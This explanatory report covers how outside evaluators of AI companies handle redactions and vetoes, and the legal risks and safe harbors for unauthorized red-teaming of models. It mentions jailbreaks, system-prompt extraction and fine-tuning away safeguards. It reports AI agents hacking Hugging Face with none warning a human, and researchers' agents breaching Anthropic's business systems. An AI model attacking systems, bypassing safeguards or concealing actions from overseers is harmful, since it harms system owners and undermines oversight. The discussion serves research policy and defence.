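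The investigators calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. They believed the true figure was 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking 7.5% was too high. Readers can't check those reasons, but they do have other evidence. The investigators also traced 100 random messages, and only two clearly came from a period lost to a reset, which fits the lower figure.

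The investigators put a redaction summary at the top of the report. In it, they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. They tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction. If they had failed to agree on the description of an important one, they would have told readers in the summary that it existed.

This is a useful safeguard, but it covers only redactions. OpenAI also commented on the rest of the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those changes probably improved the report. But a company can soften a finding through emphasis and tone without removing any facts, and readers can't see the earlier drafts.

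OpenAI had another advantage because it read every draft of the investigators' report, while they didn't see OpenAI's before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. A reader could easily take this to mean that METR and Redwood had checked OpenAI's account, though that was outside their scope.

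### What the investigators held back themselves

Evaluators can also soften a report before the company asks them to. The investigators disclosed that their worry about discouraging future invitations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The report gives some reason to believe them. It includes findings that are plainly bad for OpenAI. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack, and the investigators found none that warned a human. An evaluator who mainly wanted to please the company would have played down such findings.

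But readers can't tell which judgment calls the investigators meant. The investigators may have cut a harsh adjective or a minor finding. A redaction summary doesn't show these changes, because OpenAI never had to ask for them. Readers can reasonably assume that most of the changes favored the company, so a mild criticism in such a report may originally have been stronger.

An evaluator can limit this problem by giving the first full draft and the final version to a colleague who doesn't deal with the company. The colleague lists every finding that the final version omits or weakens, and the authors have to justify each change. This is extra work for a small team with a deadline, but one person can do it in a day or two. The evaluator can then tell readers how many findings it left out for reasons other than accuracy or secrecy.

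### Judging each redaction

When METR reviews a risk report written by Anthropic, it reads the full text and then tells the public whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. METR used the same four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | October 2025 | March 2026 |
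|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did the company remove, and how much? | Small passages about training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification: are the stated reasons correct? | Yes. The passages could help people misuse models or help competitors | Mostly, but METR would have relabeled one |
| Balance: do the company's interests justify the loss to the public? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
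| Materiality: did the missing text affect METR's view of the report? | Yes, for details of how the models differed | Not much |

The criteria are useful because each must be judged separately. In March 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold a passage removed for "public safety reasons", but thought the stated reasons should also include operational security. The difference matters because readers may accept more secrecy to protect the public than to protect a company's own systems.

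When a company has good reason to redact important evidence, it can still tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. In 2025, METR relied on unpublished information about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was likely to be than an earlier model. METR asked Anthropic to summarize its redactions. Anthropic then disclosed, without publishing the number, that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

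Anthropic has since said that it will ask every reviewer who sees redacted text, inside or outside the company, whether the redactions are appropriate. Other companies could do the same with little extra work, since the reviewer has to read the full text anyway.

METR can apply the criteria only to text that a company wrote and then removed, so a company can avoid having redactions judged by leaving secrets out of the first draft. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR had no specific redactions to judge. But Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence.

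The materiality criterion is also narrower than it sounds, because METR asks whether a redaction matters to its own disagreements with the report. A redacted passage could be irrelevant to those disagreements and still interest a regulator or a rival researcher.

Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026, including anything METR wrote about redactions. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check METR's review for leaks rather than approve its conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training. METR's criticisms of the redactions were mild, so they don't show how Anthropic would have reacted to harsh criticism.

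METR lets readers see how its reviews changed. After Anthropic revised its report in March, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones, but listed them in an appendix. In May it published both its original and its updated review, and it recommends the original (METR, 2026). Otherwise, readers would have seen only Anthropic's improved report and a friendlier review, and might have thought Anthropic's first version was just as good.

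### Writing a useful redaction statement

A redaction statement should cover both what the company could do and what it did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give one of the better examples in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They also say that it made no redactions, that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments. METR published their review on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced terms without a veto, but the reviewers had started under the old terms.

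Evaluators can also list what they left out, which helps readers judge whether the redactions affected the conclusions. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato named three kinds of redacted material in an online discussion: details of a checklist about the model, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

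A fuller statement could combine these elements and add the evaluator's own omissions. With invented numbers, it might read:

> The company could redact confidential information but could not block this report. It asked for 14 redactions. The evaluator accepted 11 and marked each one in the text. Two of the accepted redactions removed evidence for the conclusion of chapter 3. The evaluator also reworded four findings after the company commented on them, and left out one minor finding to protect its relationship with the company.

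Few evaluators would enjoy publishing the last clause. Having to write it might persuade them to put the finding back.

### A test for readers

Anyone reading an outside evaluation of an AI company can ask four questions:

1. *Who set the scope?* If the company chose the questions and dates, look for what happened just before and after, and for anything the evaluators agreed not to judge.
2. *What did the company withhold?* Look for the kind of information, the reason and the effect on the conclusions. "No redactions" means little if the evaluators never received the sensitive material.
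3. *Who could block publication?* If the company could, the public sees only the reports it let through. Give more weight to criticism in such a report than to praise.
4. *May the evaluator say so?* If the contract forbids evaluators to mention redactions or a veto, their silence tells readers nothing. When a report doesn't mention the terms, ask the evaluator whether it is free to disclose them.

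## Testing a model without the company's permission

Researchers who test a model through an ordinary account don't have to negotiate redactions with the company or let it veto their draft. But the company hasn't promised them any protection either, so it can close their accounts and, in some circumstances, could sue them.

Researchers working without companies' permission have found many weaknesses in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that used rarely spoken languages or strings of odd text, and others that used a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. Many of these tests broke the rules of the service being tested.

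### Terms of service and closed accounts

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. They usually include a usage policy that bans certain requests and uses of the model. Researchers who want to know whether a model's guardrails work have to try to bypass them, but Anthropic's policy of September 2025, for example, forbids deliberately bypassing them to get harmful output unless Anthropic has authorized it.

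Breaking a contract isn't a crime. The company can sue, but to collect much money it has to show that the breach caused a loss. X, formerly Twitter, struggled to show this when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech there. X said the nonprofit had broken its terms by collecting posts, and blamed the nonprofit for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech. The nonprofit still had to pay for a defense, and a doctoral student facing the same complaint might take down their paper instead.

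Researchers are much more likely to lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The public example is Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney banned Southen twice. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

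Account suspensions can also affect which models researchers test. One team studying *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments. Ernie worked best in Chinese, and its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. A suspension can also stop unrelated work. If four students share a laboratory's account and one tests jailbreaks, all four may lose access.

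### When does a test become hacking?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one was given. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a company can sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a suspected attack can count toward the $5,000, so a company could reach that amount quickly.

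For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money did not exceed authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed authorized access when they enter files or parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

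Under this reasoning, someone with a valid account who sends a model a jailbreak prompt probably isn't hacking, because they are allowed to send the model prompts. They probably are hacking if the prompt makes an AI agent open another customer's files. A request for the model's hidden instructions falls somewhere in between, because the researcher is allowed to send the request but the company never meant to show anyone the instructions.

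A researcher who opens a new account after being banned takes a much bigger legal risk than one who breaks the usage policy for the first time. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power had violated the act by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. Power had also switched internet addresses to get around a block. An automated suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and *Van Buren* came later, so a court might treat someone in Southen's position differently.

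In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the policy, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher must be testing, investigating or fixing a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy greatly reduces a careful researcher's risk of a federal charge, but the department can withdraw it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

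It also leaves out much AI research. Getting a chatbot to reveal a stranger's medical records exposes a security flaw, but showing that it gives worse career advice to people with foreign names probably doesn't, although that test is harmless and its result may matter more.

### What copyright law forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 largely to stop people from breaking the copy protection on films and music, but the law also covers software. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each jailbreak prompt as a separate act, the damages for 10,000 prompts could be $2 million to $25 million. No court has done this, but a university lawyer may worry about it.

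Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, wanted it to cover research on other harmful output too. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in to stress the value of such research. Groups representing the film and software industries opposed the exemption. Two organizations that license copy protection for discs warned that the exemption could cover Blu-ray players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them.

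The Register recommended denying the exemption, but the reasoning helps researchers. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), the research was valuable and the law probably didn't forbid it in the first place. To control access, a measure must require some information or process before letting anyone in, as a password does. A model's safeguards don't work that way, because an almost endless variety of prompts can get through them, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

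| What the researcher does | The Register's view in 2024 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention if the login is valid | Another ban, or a claim under the hacking law |
| Attacks the login system itself | Could be circumvention | Prosecution for hacking |
| Spaces out queries to stay within a rate limit | Closer to obeying the limit than evading it | Very little |
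| Switches internet addresses to evade a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | Suspension |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not circumvention | Suspension or a contract claim |
| Fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing | Unlikely to violate section 1201 | Suspension or a contract claim |

New accounts that break a company's terms don't violate this particular law, though the Register added in a footnote that the office wasn't approving of them.

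The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. Southen had finished the project, and the team that tested Ernie had cited suspensions, not copyright law. Longpre and colleagues had pointed out that OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to build its copyright case, but the Register found the accusation vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. This was a fair reading of the examples, but people who drop a project for fear of a lawsuit rarely write a paper about it, so their cases are easy to miss.

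The Commerce Department's NTIA supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that a prompt that extracts a model's hidden instructions does circumvent an access control, because the company trained the model not to reveal them. Extracting hidden instructions is therefore one of the techniques whose legality is least settled under both laws, and researchers who don't need the instructions can reduce their legal risk by not extracting them.

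The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Register's reasoning good news because researchers now have an official explanation of why common methods don't violate section 1201. But a judge doesn't have to follow that reasoning, and the Register limited most of the findings to the evidence in the record, which was thin. If a judge disagrees, researchers have no exemption to protect them. The Register reasonably answered that an exemption could suggest that any research outside it is illegal.

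Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools made mainly for circumvention, which could affect researchers who publish their tools. The exemptions granted every three years don't cover this ban. GitHub, where many researchers post code, received a record number of circumvention claims in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub said a few very large takedowns might explain the record.

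### The next round of exemptions

The exemption for good-faith security research will probably continue through the next exemption period, which runs from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review after opponents objected.

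That exemption won't help most people who test commercial chatbots. It requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of whoever owns or operates the computer, and a chatbot runs on the company's computers. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to interpret the exemption as covering at least some research on AI bias and similar harms, but the Register declined.

The office has sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Replies are due on March 22, 2027. Researchers who want an exemption may want to check whether one of the ten classes would cover their work, because the deadline for new proposals passed in August.

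A general statement that the law has a chilling effect did little to support an exemption in the 2024 decision. A dated email in which a university's lawyer stopped a particular test because of section 1201 would be much more persuasive. Supporters would also have to address the Register's other concern, that an exemption for using someone else's servers without permission could invite abuse. A large test uses a lot of computing, and the company pays for any part the researcher doesn't cover.

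### The safe harbors proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere before publishing their proposal in March 2024. Four of the seven companies had a researcher access program. Inflection and Midjourney offered researchers no legal protection and had no bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal a suspension.

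Companies that did protect researchers mostly covered traditional security work, such as finding a way into someone else's account. They usually didn't cover jailbreaks or tests for hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little assurance to someone about to publish findings that would embarrass the company.

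The review of policies is a useful record of early 2024. The evidence about researchers' behavior is weaker because it came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which they acknowledged left out people who had already been scared off. In their experience, researchers weren't sure when to warn a company or how much of a method to publish, and some chose milder topics to avoid trouble. Much of the work was on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own machines without the risk of losing an account.

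The paper asked companies for two promises. The first was a *legal safe harbor*, under which a company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its published rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued, the company would state that the research was done in good faith.

A *technical safe harbor* would protect outside researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalize good-faith research. If it suspended someone, it would explain why, allow an appeal, and restore the account if the suspension was a mistake. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

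In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

Researchers need a company to promise both that it won't sue them and that it won't close their accounts. A promise not to sue is little help to someone whose account is closed on the second day of a project, and someone who keeps the account may still stop after receiving a lawyer's letter. Even together, the promises wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution, and some output, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create whatever the purpose.

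OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its legal safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though the scope was still unclear, according to the paper. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024). They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but hadn't done the same for people who study AI safety.

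### What companies allow now

The main developers now pay for some attacks on their models' safeguards, but usually under conditions they set in advance. Their general terms still ban many of the same attacks.

| Company | General rule | Bounty for model behavior | Help for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No deliberate bypassing of guardrails to get harmful output without authorization (2025) | Up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that works on many dangerous questions, by invitation (2025) | Free credits for safety research |
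| Google | No jailbreaking except in its own testing programs (2024) | The AI bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content (2025) | Credits for academics |
| OpenAI | No bypassing of safety mitigations (2024) | $25,000 for one prompt that defeated the biology safeguards, by application and under an NDA (2025) | Credits for approved projects |

These documents change often and without much publicity, so a researcher should read the versions in force on the day of the test.

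Google's terms allow jailbreaking within its testing programs, but its AI bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and Google asks people who find harmful content to report it with the product's feedback button. Google chose this approach because a single harmful answer is harder to score and fix than a security hole. But a researcher who uses the button doesn't learn whether the test was allowed.

On its disclosure page, OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws." That may not cover a researcher studying political bias. Specialized bounties are clearer about what they cover, but they can limit publication. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty barred participants from publishing their prompts or findings without permission.

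Researcher access programs reduce cost more than legal risk. Credits pay for queries, but the researcher still may not break the usage policy unless the company separately agrees. An applicant should therefore describe in the application any planned prompts the policy forbids and ask for a written exception, even though this gives the company a chance to refuse.

HackerOne (2026) tried to standardize that permission in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, takes no legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also supports researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Unlike that policy, it covers AI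 safety and unintended behavior.

HackerOne's AI framework comes close to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. Adoption is optional, even for HackerOne's customers, so a researcher has to check the rules of the particular program. Anthropic is a customer, for example, but that alone doesn't mean it has adopted the framework.

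### Can a safe harbor shelter attackers?

Companies can reasonably object that a criminal looking for help with a weapon and a biologist checking whether a model would provide it may type the same words. If a company has promised to leave researchers alone, the criminal will claim to be one. Even an honest researcher may have an account stolen, as METR did with one of its keys, or publish a jailbreak that criminals copy the next day.

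The objection is weak against a legal safe harbor, which protects researchers only if they followed its rules. A court can check that afterwards. A criminal who used the model's answers to hurt someone would have broken the rules, so the company could still sue, and its promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. That promise is also unlikely to lead many criminals to target the model.

Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to decide quickly and with little information. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month for dangerous prompts, and 50 of them belong to researchers. All 10,000 users say they were doing research, and the company's reviewers accept 90% of the real researchers and 2% of everyone else. They restore 45 researchers' accounts and 199 others, so more than four out of five restored accounts belong to people who weren't doing research.

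Registering researchers in advance would change those numbers. Suppose the same 50 researchers and 10 impostors apply before they start. If reviewers approve 45 of the researchers and 5 of the impostors, 45 of the 50 approved accounts belong to real researchers. These numbers are invented, but the difference is realistic because most people who misuse a model won't first fill in a form with their name and employer.

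Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and other trusted organizations could vet their own researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company could still exclude its critics by choosing friendly partners, so the paper proposed letting the US government's National AI Research Resource help choose the partners.

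Southen is an artist and would have had no university to vouch for the project. A company that relies on registration therefore still needs to let unregistered researchers appeal a suspension, even if it reviews their appeals much more strictly. It can ask for a test plan written before the suspension, which a researcher will often have and an impostor usually won't.

Good faith is also easier to judge from people's actions than from their stated intentions. IBM (2025) requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm and to use what they learn mainly for security or safety. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask before trying something borderline. If the researcher and the company still disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. That is better than letting the company decide alone, but HackerOne's guidance doesn't name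 anyone to settle the dispute. A panel with one member from outside the company could settle the few disputes that matter.

A written safe harbor also benefits the company. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, clearly authorizing research may help a company distinguish it from a data breach under privacy laws, some of which don't define a reportable breach precisely. A company with vague rules may have to decide whether it has a breach to report after a researcher has already seen customers' names.

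### Facebook and New York University

In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising on Facebook. It sent the researchers the ads that volunteers saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. That October Facebook told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's own tools for studying ads.

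Facebook said the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it. It also cited its privacy program under an FTC order that followed a $5 billion settlement over earlier privacy failures. The researchers replied that the extension collected ads, not private posts, and that the people in question were advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

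Two days later Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then a Facebook spokesman had acknowledged to *Wired* that the order didn't require the suspensions. The spokesman said it required only a privacy program with rules, and that the researchers had broken those rules.

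Facebook had some reason to be cautious, because three years earlier the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had used data that an academic collected through a Facebook app. A company with that history can't let everyone with a university affiliation collect data. But Facebook could have asked the FTC before acting, and given the regulator's answer, it would have had to defend the decision as its own.

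The FTC's letter didn't restore the researchers' accounts. They had no contractual right to access, and the FTC had said only that Facebook was free to make an exception. But their extension kept working because it ran in volunteers' browsers. A researcher studying a chatbot could also ask volunteers to donate conversations, with their consent and the names removed, so that a single suspension doesn't end the project.

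### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, researchers at the startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

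Both could be right, because a bounty's rules can be stricter than common practice. Security researchers often prove that a system is vulnerable by going a little way into it, and many companies accept this if the researchers stop at once and report it. But a company can also put a system off limits. Whether Cathedral acted in good faith depends largely on details such as when its agents first saw private data, what they did next and how soon the researchers told Anthropic.

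The legal risk is clearer than with a jailbreak, which gets an unwanted answer from a model the researcher is allowed to use. Outsiders aren't allowed to read a company's salary records at all. If Anthropic's bounty rules didn't authorize the entry, the hacking law could apply even to people with good intentions. Anthropic can promise not to sue over its own systems, but this software belonged to another company, and Anthropic can't make that promise for a supplier or for the customers whose details were exposed.

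Agents made it harder for researchers to stay within the rules. An agent that opens a folder called "payroll" may copy the contents before anyone looks, whereas a person can close the folder again. Researchers who use agents should therefore block their agents' access to forbidden systems with technical controls instead of relying on an instruction, and have a person approve entry into each new system.

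Under the rules Longpre and colleagues proposed, both sides would have known that a researcher who came across private data had to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy. A company that wants researchers to accept those rules should state them before anyone finds a flaw and be willing to let someone else judge disputes about them.

### Before starting a test

A researcher about to test a commercial model without an agreement can lower the risk a good deal in a day or two of preparation:

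1. *Choose the target.* If a model with downloadable weights can answer the question, test that one on your own machines. Check its license first.
2. *Save the rules.* Keep dated copies of the terms, the usage policy, the bounty rules and any safe harbor. Mark every clause that the test would break.
3. *Check what the safe harbor covers.* It should name both the system and the kind of test. Permission to look for security flaws may not include tests for bias or dangerous advice.
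4. *Ask about anything borderline.* Describe the test in writing and keep the answer. If nobody replies, don't treat that as permission.
5. *Talk to the university or employer.* Find out whether it would pay for a lawyer, and whether an ethics board has to approve the work. Someone working alone can ask the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that advises security researchers.
6. *Write a test plan with a date on it.* State the question, the kinds of prompts, the maximum number of queries and when you will stop. It will help in an appeal.
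7. *Use a separate account under your real name.* Keep colleagues' work off it, pay for what you use and stay within the rate limits.
8. *Rule out illegal output.* Get legal advice before testing anything that might produce sexual images of children or restricted information about weapons.
9. *Stay out of other people's data.* If some appears, stop, report it and ask a lawyer before deleting anything that might be evidence.
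10. *Plan the disclosure.* Tell the company what you found and when you intend to publish. Ninety days is a common wait for a flaw that others could exploit, though a finding about bias may need none. Never ask for money in return for silence.
11. *Publish no more than readers need.* They may need the success rate and a few shortened examples, but seldom a working prompt for the most dangerous case.
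12. *If the company bans you or sends a letter, stop.* Save your records, appeal in writing and speak to a lawyer before opening another account.

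## Laws and public bodies that change the risk

A contract can't stop a court from ordering a company or an evaluator to hand over documents, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind anyone else. A law could offer more protection, and it could also make a company give access to evaluators it would rather refuse. So far, governments have done more to encourage access than to protect the people who give or receive it.

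### Government testers

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and neither can compel a developer to provide one. CAISI also has a weak legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the executive branch set it up and Congress has never formally authorized it. The House draft described there would have authorized it, with $100 million a year for three years. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that four senators introduced a similar bill in February 2026. One of them, Maria Cantwell, included a federal role in testing in her October principles for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In the meantime, an executive order in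 June asked developers for early access to their models, but a later president could withdraw the order.

A company that shares a secret with CAISI gets some protection that a private evaluator can't offer. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. British law has similar exemptions.

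Despite these rules, a company can waive privilege over a memo from its lawyers by showing it to CAISI. But under a federal evidence rule, showing one document to a federal agency usually doesn't waive privilege over related documents that the company held back. The rule's drafters considered preserving privilege over the disclosed document against everyone except the agency, but left that protection out.

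A company that lets CAISI test its models should also ask which other agencies will see the results. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). If the agreement with CAISI doesn't limit sharing inside the government, the company's lawyers will assume that CAISI's report could reach an agency that investigates companies, such as the FTC.

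The UK institute's access to models also depends on the US government. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the UK until US authorities had tested them. The institute had already not been given access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to that model.

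The request was apparently not based on any law, but the companies had good reason to comply. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The US government reversed its position in October. On October 12, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A developer planning a British test should therefore allow for an objection from its own government, perhaps a week before release.

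### Which rules require outside evaluation?

The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | What developers have to do | Protection it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, with major developers signed up | Arrange outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators |
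| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose how they use outside evaluators | Covers employees who report serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | None for evaluators |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing, because audits are optional | A court may consider that the company had an audit |
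| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the US House | Have yearly audits, plus continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | Immunity for licensed assessors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, not binding | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

### The European code

Companies that sign the EU code promise to bring in independent evaluators before they release a model with serious risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release.

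The companies also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model and publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

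This comes close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so a researcher it doesn't know, with an ordinary account, may not qualify. An evaluator who lost an account would probably have to complain to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and wait for it to act.

The AI Office also has powers over companies that didn't sign, such as Meta. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, but it doesn't bind American courts on what counts as privileged.

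A signatory therefore has a practical reason to admit evaluators it chooses itself. If it refuses all evaluators, it loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the act, and the AI Office may choose the evaluators instead.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require outside evaluation. An earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed had included third-party audits, but the legislature left them out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a cautious lawyer may make the description vague. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach but requires developers to report serious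 incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's 15 days.

Two newer California laws regulate auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the law as enacted on September 9, 2026, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, says that it is voluntary and takes effect on January 1. The companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors starting January 1, 2029, but it applies only to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a company follows its SB 53 framework, but not testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

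An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certified system an affirmative defense against some claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They could have defeated a lawsuit even if the plaintiff proved the basic facts. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from a model. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), this is a sign that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

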